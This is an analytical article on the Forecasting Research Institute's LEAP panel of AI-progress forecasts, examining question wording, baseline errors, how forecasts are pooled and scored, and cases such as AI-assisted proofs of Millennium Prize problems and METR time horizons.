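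Each of these measures could also change for reasons unrelated to AI improving itself. Some panelists attributed high valuations and data centre construction to a financial bubble, and some blamed weak junior hiring on the state of the economy. The measures are more informative together. The same people answer every question, so FRI can check whether those who expect high coding scores also expect tiny, valuable companies. It plans to look for such clusters of opinion, which it calls schools of thought.

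### What respondents see and do

Panelists complete each wave on an online platform called Quorum. A typical question, from Wave 1, asked what percentage of US ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 2030 would be in vehicles that need no human intervention, at least under limited conditions. Respondents first read that Waymo was the only company providing such trips, and learned which cities it operated in and where it planned to expand. They then saw a *historical baseline* (an estimate of the current value) and the rules for resolving the question, with links to the sources.

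Nobody published the current percentage, so FRI estimated it. Waymo had reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week, or about 36,000 a day, and FRI put total US ride-hailing trips at about 13.6 million a day, which gives roughly 0.27%. The median expert forecast for 2030 was 20%, about 75 times as high. FRI later interviewed Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the launch paper, about how he approached this question in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

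Respondents enter forecasts by typing numbers into boxes or by dragging points on a chart that includes any past values. FRI asks for a rationale with every forecast. Experts' rationales averaged 92 words, and 8% of them were longer than 200 words, compared with 23% of superforecasters' rationales. Panelists can change their answers for a short time, and FRI analyses the final version.

| Group | Median time per survey | Payment per survey | Payment per hour at the median time |
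|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 44 minutes | $166.67 | $227 |
| Superforecasters | 90 minutes | $83.33 | $56 |
| Public | 29 minutes | $8 | $17 |

The hourly figures are calculated from the other two columns and exclude prizes for accuracy and for good rationales. They are probably too high, because the timer stops when a respondent leaves the survey page, even to look something up. Superforecasters receive half as much as experts and spend about twice as long, so the fee alone cannot explain how much effort people put in.

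### Correcting answers and removing respondents

The platform should reject impossible answers, but respondents can sometimes enter them when editing a forecast. FRI changes percentages below zero to zero and those above 100 to 100. If someone's three values are out of order, so that the 25% value is higher than the 50% value, FRI drops that person's forecast for the question.

FRI made two further corrections that depend on the subject. AI had already scored 19% on FrontierMath when Wave 1 began, and a record cannot fall, so FRI raised any lower forecast to 19%. It also capped forecasts of job growth at 4,000 percentage points, a high limit that still allows a forecast of 41 times as many jobs. Neither correction fixes a misunderstanding of the question. Someone who forecasts a record of 10% has probably misread it, but FRI still counts that person among its most pessimistic forecasters.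 However, all these checks together affected less than 1% of forecasts, and a few odd answers barely change a median.

FRI's rule for removing respondents altogether is lenient, because it applies only to people who are both very fast and very terse. Someone who averages 16 minutes a survey and writes one-word rationales would pass. The rule also cannot detect a long rationale copied from a chatbot.

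### A question that respondents read in opposing ways

These checks catch careless individuals, but they don't help when careful people understand a question differently. That happened with the Wave 3 question FRI dropped, which asked what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI-powered tutoring or teaching tools. Murphy and colleagues report that forecasters interpreted it in opposing ways.

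The background material may have contributed. FRI had no figure for the share of school time the question was about, so it gave related figures, including that 75% of schoolchildren in a global survey had used AI and that 49% of American pupils used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least once a week. Both of these are shares of pupils, not of time. FRI put the school week at 28 hours, so if every pupil used an AI tool for one hour each school day, the correct answer would be about 18%. A forecaster who thought the question was about the share of pupils who use AI would have answered 100% for the same future.

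Less severe versions of this problem remain in questions that FRI kept. In Wave 2, experts forecast what share of sales of newly approved US drugs would come from "AI-discovered" drugs. For 2040, a quarter of them forecast 10% or less and another quarter forecast 50% or more. According to FRI's analysis of the rationales, people with high forecasts mostly interpreted "AI-discovered" broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to doubt that narrow tools would count. One asked whether older statistical methods were AI at all. Some of the gap between the forecasts therefore comes from different definitions of "AI-discovered" rather than different expectations about medicine.

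A precise definition can also make forecasts hard to interpret. FRI asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would be "AI-engaged" in 2030, meaning that the abstract contains at least one term from a list of AI keywords. The median expert forecast was 25% to 30%, depending on the field, compared with 2% or 3% in 2022. But many respondents gave low figures because they expected scientists to use AI so routinely that they would stop mentioning it, as they no longer mention using a computer.

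FRI would not have known any of this from the numbers alone, which is a strong reason to collect rationales. Murphy and colleagues add that a long-running panel lets them improve a question before asking it again. But if the wording changes, a difference between the old and new answers may come from the new wording rather than from forecasters changing their minds.

### Shared background and independent forecasts

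Better background material might have saved the schools question, but Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts become less independent when everyone reads the same material, which may weaken the "wisdom of the crowd". An error that every forecaster takes from that material will not cancel out, however many people take part.

FRI's background information contained errors. In Wave 1, its table of blue-collar jobs listed the 2024 total as 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The growth rate printed below the table, 2.67%, was correct, but a respondent who calculated it from the totals would have got 11.3%. In Wave 3, FRI told panelists that AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version had a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who expected use to grow fivefold would have forecast 10% from the first figure and about 20% from the second.

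Even accurate material can make experts' forecasts more similar. For the electricity question, FRI listed several published projections for 2030. One put all US data centres at between 4.6% and 9.1% of electricity demand, and another put AI alone at around 10%. Half of the experts then gave central forecasts between 5% and 10%. The projections may have been sound and the experts sensible to rely on them, but in that case the panel's median adds less to the published projections than the number of forecasters would suggest.

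Leaving out the background would probably be worse. Few people know what percentage of American electricity goes to AI. Without a baseline, two panelists who both expected a sevenfold increase could give very different forecasts because they started from different guesses about the present. Their disagreement about the current figure would look like disagreement about the future. Superforecasters might also look up the figure more often than the public, and FRI could then mistake a difference in research for a difference in judgement.

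FRI could measure the effect by showing the published projections to a random half of the panel. It has run related experiments on the default values in its interactive charts and on the order of the options. Murphy and colleagues say the results will appear in a later report.

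## Combining the forecasts: work hours assisted by AI

In Wave 3, FRI asked what percentage of US work hours would involve generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. Respondents gave 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles for each date, and the 50th is their *central forecast*. For 2030, the median expert's central forecast was 18%. Superforecasters gave similar answers, and the median member of the public forecast 10%.

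People with high forecasts expected Microsoft, Google and other companies to build AI into software that office workers already use, so that nobody would have to decide to adopt it. People with low forecasts argued that organisations change slowly and that bartenders and plumbers have little use for AI. One respondent asked how to count a brief that used to take five hours and now takes AI half an hour. If only the half hour counts, AI could do most of an office's writing while the measured share of AI-assisted hours stayed low.

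None of this shows in the single figure of 18%, so Murphy and colleagues give three ranges alongside it.

### Three ranges around 18%

| Range for 2030 | How FRI calculates it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 9% to 30% | Ranks the experts' central forecasts and takes the middle half | How much experts disagree with one another |
| 9% to 28% | Takes the median of the experts' 25% values and the median of their 75% values | How unsure a typical expert is |
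| 7.3% to 34.6% | Combines all the experts' probability distributions and takes the middle half of the result | Disagreement and uncertainty together |

The range from 9% to 30% shows how much experts disagreed. A quarter of them had a central forecast of 9% or less, and another quarter had one of 30% or more. The range from 9% to 28% runs from the median 25% value to the median 75% value, so it shows how uncertain experts typically were about their own forecasts. The two ranges nearly match by coincidence. For 2025, the middle half of central forecasts ran from 3% to 5.1%, a narrower range than the 2.5% to 6% between the median 25% and 75% values.

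The values 9%, 18% and 28% are also three separate medians, and perhaps no expert gave all three. When Murphy and colleagues write that the median expert gives a 75% chance of at least 9%, they mean that 9% was the median of the experts' 25% values. Their wording can be confusing. For example, they write that half of experts "believe" private investment in AI will be between $196 billion and $400 billion in 2030. Half of the central forecasts fell in that range, but many of those experts thought a figure outside it quite possible.

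Of the three ranges, only 7.3% to 34.6% describes the chance of an outcome. If you chose an expert at random, with the odds set by FRI's weights, and then chose an outcome at random from that expert's probability distribution, it would fall in this range half the time. Unlike a pollster's margin of error, which shrinks as the sample grows, all three ranges would stay about the same if the panel added a thousand experts with the same mix of views.

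### From three values to a pooled distribution

To build the pooled distribution, FRI needs a complete curve showing how likely each respondent thinks every possible outcome is. It has only three points on each curve, so it fills in the rest with a standard formula. For a quantity with limits at both ends, such as a percentage, it uses a beta distribution, which can lean to either side. For a quantity with a limit at only one end, such as investment, which cannot fall below zero, it uses a gamma distribution.

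A computer finds the beta distribution between 0% and 100% whose 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are closest to the respondent's three values, measured by the sum of squared differences. The distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot match all three values exactly.

FRI then combines the individual curves into a pooled curve by taking the weighted average of their heights at each possible outcome. The weights are the same ones it uses to correct for who joined the panel. FRI draws random values from the pooled curve to find its quartiles. Statisticians call this kind of mixture a linear opinion pool. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to work from the early 1960s.

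Mixing curves can give a very different result from averaging the values experts enter. Suppose one expert gives 8%, 10% and 12%, and another gives 28%, 30% and 32%. Averaging their values gives 18%, 20% and 22%, a confident forecast centred on a figure neither expert thinks likely. The pooled curve has two humps, and its middle half runs from 10% to 30%. FRI's method of taking the median of each value across the panel describes a typical expert, but it can hide a split between camps. The pooled curve would show the split, though it may not resemble any single expert's view.

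### Splitting the variation

The pooled distribution for 2030 is wide, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. To find out how much of that comes from experts who are unsure and how much from experts who disagree, Murphy and colleagues use the law of total variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and for a mixture it divides exactly into two parts:

**total variance = mean of the individual variances + variance of the individual means**

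In symbols, if person *i* has weight wᵢ, mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and μ is the weighted mean of everyone's means, then

σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

In a hypothetical example, two experts have equal weights. One expert's distribution has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the other's has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 12.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
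|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within each person | (4² + 12²) / 2 = (16 + 144) / 2 | 80 |
| Mean of the two means | (10 + 30) / 2 | 20 |
| Disagreement between them | ((10 − 20)² + (30 − 20)²) / 2 | 100 |
| Total variance | 80 + 100 | 180 |

Uncertainty accounts for 44% of the total here and disagreement for 56%. Nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the expert with the wider distribution, because squaring gives large deviations disproportionate weight. A high share of uncertainty can therefore mean that most people are fairly unsure or that a few are extremely unsure.

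In the combined forecast of AI-assisted work hours in 2030, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement between them for 47%. If all the experts had the same mean forecast but stayed as unsure as they are now, the standard deviation would fall only from 22 points to about 16.

Uncertainty makes up a larger share of the variance at shorter range. For 2025, the pooled standard deviation was 5.7 points, and uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance. These figures imply that disagreement among experts grows slightly faster than their uncertainty between 2025 and 2030. Disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.4 points for 2025 and 15 for 2030, a more than fourfold increase, while uncertainty alone would produce about 4.6 and 16, an increase of about three and a half times.

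Across all questions on which respondents could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to respondents' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement among them. A policymaker who consults a single expert, even one who gives an honest range, will therefore miss about half of the variation in expert opinion.

The share of variance that comes from disagreement differs from question to question. It is 59% for forecasts of sales of AI-discovered drugs in 2030. Some of that probably reflects the confusion over what counts as "AI-discovered", because the formula counts different interpretations of a question as disagreement about the future. The same could be true of work hours if some respondents counted the half hour that AI spends on a brief and others counted the five hours it replaces.

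### What the fitted curves add

Half of each respondent's probability lies below their 25% value or above their 75% value, and FRI did not ask how they would spread it there. Someone who answers 9%, 18% and 28% has placed a quarter of the probability between 28% and 100%. If outcomes in that top quarter average 35%, the person's mean is five points lower than if they average 55%, and the variance changes by even more. The curve FRI chose determines how the probability is spread in these ranges, and Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails.

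The standard deviation of 22 points and the split of 53% to 47% both depend on those tails. The pooled quartiles, 7.3% and 34.6%, depend on them less, although a respondent whose 75th percentile is 20% still affects how much of the pool lies above 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues also report the two simpler ranges because these come directly from the answers, not the curves. A difference of a few points between two questions' variance splits may come more from the curves than from the experts. FRI could reduce the problem by also asking for 5th and 95th percentiles, but that would lengthen an already tiring survey.

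### Why most headlines are medians

Forecasts of the share of work hours assisted by AI have a long upper tail, with a tenth of experts giving central forecasts above 40%. Such answers would pull up a mean but barely move a median, so FRI reports medians for most questions.

It makes an exception when respondents divide 100% among several options, as they did for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Suppose three people answer as follows:

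| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Person B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Person C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 33% | 37% | 30% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 50%, whereas means always add up to 100%. But means are more sensitive to extreme forecasts. On the actual question, the experts' mean forecast for rapid progress was 23%, compared with a median of 20%. The difference is small, but "the average expert" in FRI's reports does not mean the same thing as "the median expert".

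### Other ways of combining forecasts

The pooled distribution is better suited to describing what experts think than to making the best possible forecast from their answers. Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the events to which they give a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time. Pooling many well-calibrated forecasts usually doesn't produce a well-calibrated forecast.

Suppose two people forecast whether two fair coins both landed heads, and each person sees a different coin. A person who sees heads gives a 50% chance, a person who sees tails gives 0%, and both are perfectly calibrated. If both see heads, their average is 50%, but the event is certain. If only one sees heads, their average is 25%, but the event is impossible. The average is too cautious because it doesn't account for the two people having different information.

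McAndrew and colleagues describe a general proof by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting that a linear pool of calibrated distributions is too spread out. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the problem. If LEAP's experts are well calibrated, the range from 7.3% to 34.6% is therefore too wide as a forecast. But if they are overconfident and their own ranges are too narrow, pooling adds needed width. FRI will learn which is true only as more questions resolve.

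One remedy is to make the pooled forecast more extreme. If two people start at even odds and separate pieces of evidence lead each to 70%, someone with both pieces should be at about 84%, because the odds multiply to (7/3) × (7/3) = 49/9. A simple average stays at 70%. For a quantity such as work hours, the equivalent step is to narrow the distribution. McAndrew and colleagues list methods that adjust each person's distribution before mixing and others that reshape the pooled distribution.

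These adjustments can make the combined forecast overconfident when forecasters rely on the same evidence. If both forecasters reached 70% after reading the same report, the combined forecast should stay at 70% rather than rise to 84%. LEAP panelists all read the same background material, so a large adjustment would be hard to justify without past results to show how much is needed.

Another approach is to give more weight to people who have been accurate. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer questions with known answers. Those whose distributions fit the answers well get more weight, and those who fall below a threshold get none. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, cite evidence that weighting by performance gives more accurate and better calibrated results than equal weighting when experts forecast quantities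 with percentiles, as LEAP panelists do for work hours. Percentile forecasts also require fewer test questions than yes-or-no probabilities do.

Hanea and colleagues studied how to weight forecasters without using test questions. In three sets of forecasts about events, they gave more weight to people who showed signs of good judgement, such as careful reasoning or a willingness to change their mind. Most of their methods performed about equally well, and most beat both the simple average and the median. McAndrew and colleagues, however, describe the gains from elaborate methods over equal weighting as marginal and find no consensus on the best method.

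The median therefore may not be the most accurate summary of LEAP's forecasts, but FRI can calculate it without knowing how accurate each forecaster has been, and few of LEAP's questions had resolved when FRI published its first results. The median also fits FRI's purpose, because weighting by accuracy would undo the weights that make the experts resemble the people FRI invited. If FRI counted only ten economists who had proved to be excellent forecasters, the result might be more accurate about 2030, but it would no longer show what economists as a group think. FRI could publish both the median and an accuracy-weighted forecast once enough questions have resolved to score the forecasters.

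### The starting figure that doubled

No method of combining forecasts can remove an error that all the forecasters started from, such as the outdated 2% baseline in this question. FRI took that figure from a series of surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. Their 2024 paper, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, analysed more than 10,000 responses collected online from Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024.

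The survey asked people who used AI at work how many days they had used it and for how long each day. Respondents chose from bands such as 15 to 59 minutes, so the economists could calculate only a minimum and a maximum for total hours. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) gives these as 1.3% and 5.4% of all work hours. The gap comes from the width of the bands, so surveying every worker would not remove it.

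In the background material, FRI gave respondents the range from 1.3% to 5.4% and the baseline of 2.0%, which it described as the average of that range. But the average of 1.3% and 5.4% is 3.35%, and the 2.0% came from an earlier version of the study.

The economists later changed the order of their survey questions and revised the results for 2024. The October 2025 revision of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raised the late-2024 estimate of the share of workers who had used AI for work in the previous week from 23% to 27%. It also changed the rounded range for the share of work hours assisted by AI from 1–5% to 1–7%. Murphy and colleagues give the new range more precisely as 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Hardly any of the increase from 2% to 4.1% reflects growing use of AI, because both figures describe the autumn of 2024 and the St. Louis Fed reports that usage was fairly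 stable between August and November.

| Starting figure | Where it comes from | Growth implied by 18% in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | Baseline that respondents saw | 9.0 times |
| 3.35% | Midpoint of the range that respondents saw | 5.4 times |
| 4.1% | Midpoint of the revised range | 4.4 times |

The launch paper uses both the highest and lowest of these multiples. The abstract describes 18% as roughly four times the current level, while an appendix describes it as nine times FRI's estimate for September 2024. The fourfold figure correctly compares the forecast with the best available measurement, but experts may have had a different amount of growth in mind.

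Some respondents probably estimated directly how much of a working week could involve AI, and would have answered 18% whatever the baseline was. Others probably started from 2% and multiplied. One respondent with a high forecast contrasted "current usage (2% of work hours)" with research suggesting that AI could speed up about half of all work tasks, and predicted explosive growth. If everyone had applied the same ninefold growth to the correct baseline of 4.1%, the median forecast would have been 37%. Had the panel seen the correct baseline, its median forecast would probably have been between 18% and 37%, but the Wave 3 data can't narrow that range.

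The resolution rules add to the problem. FRI will use a later edition of the same study if there is one, and will take the midpoint of any range. The series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* in FRED, the St. Louis Fed's public database, uses the same midpoint. Respondents who reasoned from 2% will therefore be scored against a series that began at 4.1%.

The median expert expected AI to assist 4% of work hours at the end of 2025, double the baseline shown on the page but slightly below the revised figure for the year before. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. If it rose steadily, it was about 5.6% at the end of 2025, and at least three-quarters of the experts' central forecasts were too low. On that estimate, the share grew by only about a third in a year,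 while the median expert expected it to double in little more than a year. Experts seem to have underestimated the level and overestimated the growth, so a score based on the level alone would make them look too pessimistic about AI.

The newer data also help in judging the forecast for 2030. The period from mid-2026 to the end of 2030 is about three times as long as the one The FRED Blog covers. By the end of 2030, the share would reach about 13% if it kept gaining the same number of percentage points per quarter, or about 23% if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. The experts' forecast of 18% is midway between the two, while the public's 10% would require growth to slow.

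More users alone would probably not be enough to reach the median expert's forecast of 18%. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that the share of workers who use AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, so there is still plenty of room for growth. But when AI assisted 6.3% of work hours, 39.2% of workers had used it in the previous week. If those people work average hours, AI assists about 16% of their work time. Even if every American worker used AI that much, the total would still fall short of 18%, so the forecast also requires people to use AI for more of their working day.

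## Scoring forecasts against events: mathematics, task length and AI forecasters

FRI cannot score the work-hours forecasts for 2030 until the data exist, but it has already chosen the formulas. Murphy and colleagues use one for probabilities, another for percentiles and a third for single best guesses. Each calculates a penalty from the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. All three are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe.

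### Three formulas

For an event that will either happen or not, FRI uses the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

**Brier score = (p − o)²**

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident mistake scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

Suppose a panelist privately believes that an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

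q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The panelist has no control over the first term on the right, which reflects how uncertain the event is. The second term is zero only when the report equals the belief. If the belief is 30%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, while a report of 10% or 50% has an expected score of 0.25. But small departures from honesty raise the expected score very little. Reporting 35% instead of 30% adds only 0.0025, which would hardly deter someone who wanted to nudge the panel's median for political reasons.

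For percentiles, FRI uses the *pinball loss*, also called the S-score. If *x* is the forecast for percentile τ (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) and *y* is the outcome, then

- loss = τ(y − x) if the outcome is at or above the forecast
- loss = (1 − τ)(x − y) if the outcome is below it

Suppose a panelist answered 9%, 18% and 28% to the question about work hours, and the true figure turns out to be 12%:

| Percentile | Forecast | Error | Cost per point | Loss |
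|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 9% | 3 points too low | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50th | 18% | 6 points too high | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 75th | 28% | 16 points too high | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Total | | | | 7.75 |

For a 25th-percentile forecast, each point of overestimation adds 0.75 to the penalty and each point of underestimation adds 0.25. Raising the forecast slightly therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the outcome is more than three times as likely to be above it as below it. The expected penalty is lowest when the chance of a lower outcome is 25%, which is the definition of the 25th percentile. The same reasoning, with different weights, applies to the median and the 75th percentile.

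Panelists also score better under the formula if they judge their own uncertainty well. A panelist who answered 17%, 18% and 19% would lose 8.5 if the outcome were 12%, more than the panelist with the wide range. If the outcome were 18%, the panelist with the narrow range would lose only 0.5, compared with 4.75 for the one with the wide range.

For point estimates, FRI uses the squared error, (x − y)². This rewards a different answer from the one that the absolute error, the plain distance between forecast and outcome, would reward. Suppose a panelist thinks that 10%, 20% and 60% are equally likely, so the median is 20% and the mean is 30%:

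| Answer | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (median) | 567 | 16.7 |
| 30% (mean) | 467 | 20.0 |

Under absolute error, raising the answer by one point reduces the error by one point if the outcome is higher and increases it by one point if the outcome is lower, however far away the outcome is. The best answer is therefore the median, because the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of it. Squared error gives distant outcomes more weight, so the best answer moves towards the unlikely outcome of 60% until the probability-weighted distances above and below it are equal, which happens at the mean. The pinball loss at the 50th percentile is half the absolute error, so the median is the best answer there too.

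A panelist who understood the formulas would therefore report a median for work hours but a mean for the share of experts who will call hallucination a serious limitation. Few people are likely to do this when asked for their best guess. The difference matters only when a panelist's beliefs are lopsided, but in those cases a point estimate is not quite the same kind of answer as a central forecast.

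### From scores to prizes

FRI cannot simply add these scores up, because the pinball loss for a missed forecast of private investment in AI might be tens of billions of dollars, while a Brier score never exceeds 1. Before calculating prizes, FRI therefore subtracts each question's average score and divides by the standard deviation, often after trimming extreme values. This also adjusts for difficulty, because a panelist loses little on a question that everyone got wrong. People who join late have a chance of a prize proportional to the share of questions they answer, and answering a question never reduces that chance. Murphy and colleagues left the complete formula to a later update.

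A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the reward rises linearly with accuracy. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts, and cite a 2007 paper on the problem by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler.

Suppose 100 forecasters all believe an event has a 10% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins the whole prize. If everyone reports honestly, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 1% chance of winning. If one of them reports 0% instead and the event doesn't happen, that forecaster scores 0 and wins outright, because everyone else scores 0.01. The false report worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.10 but raises the chance of winning from 1% to 90%. Another forecaster could then profit by reporting 20%, which would win if the event did happen.

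The contest has made people with identical beliefs appear to disagree. This would be especially bad for LEAP, because disagreement among experts is one of its main findings. Scoring many questions together weakens the temptation to exaggerate, since a panelist who exaggerates on every question will usually lose on some. But anyone who has to beat hundreds of rivals still gains by giving unusual forecasts. FRI could avoid the problem with a lottery in which each panelist's chance of winning rises linearly with accuracy.

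### Whether AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven major unsolved problems in mathematics and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture, when FRI asked in Wave 2 whether AI would solve another or "substantially assist" in doing so. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%.

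Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed about his method, found reasons on both sides. The problems had been open for about a century on average, and only one had been solved. AI systems were improving quickly on mathematical benchmarks, but he did not know how much he could infer from that about problems that take intense thought over very long periods. On the other side, he gave the most weight to a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland also thought that problems that are extremely hard for people might be easier for machines, and that very powerful AI was fairly likely by 2040.

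Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the medians, but only 2% for 2027. He had read the Clay Institute's rules, which require a two-year wait after publication, and concluded that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025 to count for 2027.

LEAP panelist Benjamin Todd also gave a low forecast for 2027, but for a different reason. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he recalls giving 7%, partly because there might have been a large gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new insights.

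That gap closed faster than either the panel or Todd expected. On 11 September 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute announced that the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, had "apparently been settled" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026). Todd credits AI with the solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

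The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the correct statement, and several separately written programs had checked the reasoning. However, FRI's question requires more than a correct proof.

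FRI's resolution criteria have three parts:

- There must be credible reports by the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution.
- The solver must be an AI system, or people who testify that AI helped them substantially.
- FRI will count the help as substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI.

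If there are no credible reports from the institute by the date in question, the answer is "No".

The criteria do not require the institute to award the prize, so on a loose reading, a public statement that somebody has solved the problem would be enough. Mayland read them strictly and assumed that the institute would first have to complete its own process. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solution to appear in a suitable refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute then decides whether to convene a committee of at least three people to examine it. If experts advise that a solution is probably correct, the institute can relax its requirements for the publication, but not the two-year wait.

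The institute's latest statement doesn't clearly satisfy even the loose reading. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls Alpöge's announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". But the institute is referring to the announcement that a proof had been found and verified, and does not itself declare the problem solved. It expects the journey to human understanding of the proof to be "arduous" and defends its unhurried evaluation. FRI also needs five specialists' verdict on Claude's contribution. The question therefore looks open, even though AI has, in the ordinary sense, done what it describes.

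On the strict reading, the answer for 2027 must be "No" unless the institute changes its rules, because two years from publication would end in late 2028 at the earliest. A "Yes" by the end of 2030 is possible but not certain. Mayland notes that the institute announced that the proof of the Poincaré conjecture met the conditions for a prize seven years after the proof was published.

The choice of reading makes an enormous difference to the scores for 2027:

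| Forecast for 2027 | Score if "Yes" | Score if "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Todd: 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Mayland: 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| A hypothetical panelist: 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If FRI reads its criteria strictly, a panelist who foresaw that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 and answered 90% will get one of the worst scores on the panel. Mayland will get a nearly perfect score, which he deserves because he noticed the rule that decides the question. A panelist who answered 2% because they thought AI would be useless at mathematics will score just as well, and FRI can tell that panelist from Mayland only by reading their rationales.

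Many experts may not have known about the two-year wait. FRI's background material named the Clay Institute and linked to its website but did not mention the wait. A 10% chance by 2027 is hard to defend for anyone who expected the institute to complete the process. Some of those experts may have read the criteria loosely and forecast an announcement instead. Mayland suggested that people may have interpreted the question differently, or that the fine print had lowered their forecasts.

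LEAP's experts were still much closer than some other forecasters. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an important open problem, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. Even in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

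### A record that nearly settled the forecast during the survey

In Wave 8, FRI asked about a measure that leaves less room for legal argument, the *time horizon* estimated by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. FRI asked forecasters to predict the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any model would reach by the end of 2026.

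The longest time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Because the question is about a record, the answer cannot fall. At least half of the public's central forecasts were therefore too low before the survey ended. The median expert predicted an improvement of only 18 minutes over nearly eight months, just after the record had doubled.

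Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October judged this on track. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That figure can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts, because it is a 50% horizon, the length of tasks that models complete half the time, and METR used a new and harder set of tasks. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter. The figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes is therefore a minimum for FRI's question, and probably well below the final answer.

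If the final figure were 6.2 hours, one more doubling, the median expert would have missed by 2.8 hours. The pinball loss for a central forecast is half the error, so the loss would be 1.4 for the median expert, 1.35 for the median superforecaster and 0.1 for Todd. Todd would therefore beat the median expert by 1.3, compared with only 0.05 for the median superforecaster.

The timing also makes the scores less comparable, because a panelist who answered on 9 May could have known about the new record and one who answered on 21 April could not. To avoid rewarding late answers, FRI could compare only people who answered before METR's update, or score the later answers separately.

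The panel also forecast when a model would reach eight hours at the same success rate. The median expert expected this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours and from 3.4 to 8 hours each takes about 1.2 doublings, but the experts' medians imply that AI would make the first advance in eight months and might need up to four years for the second. Different people may have supplied the two medians, so they are only a rough guide to what any one expert thought. They do suggest that the experts as a group expected the recent pace to slow sharply.

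### When AI would match the superforecasters

FRI runs ForecastBench, which tests how accurately AI systems predict events and compares their forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. In Wave 5, the panel forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

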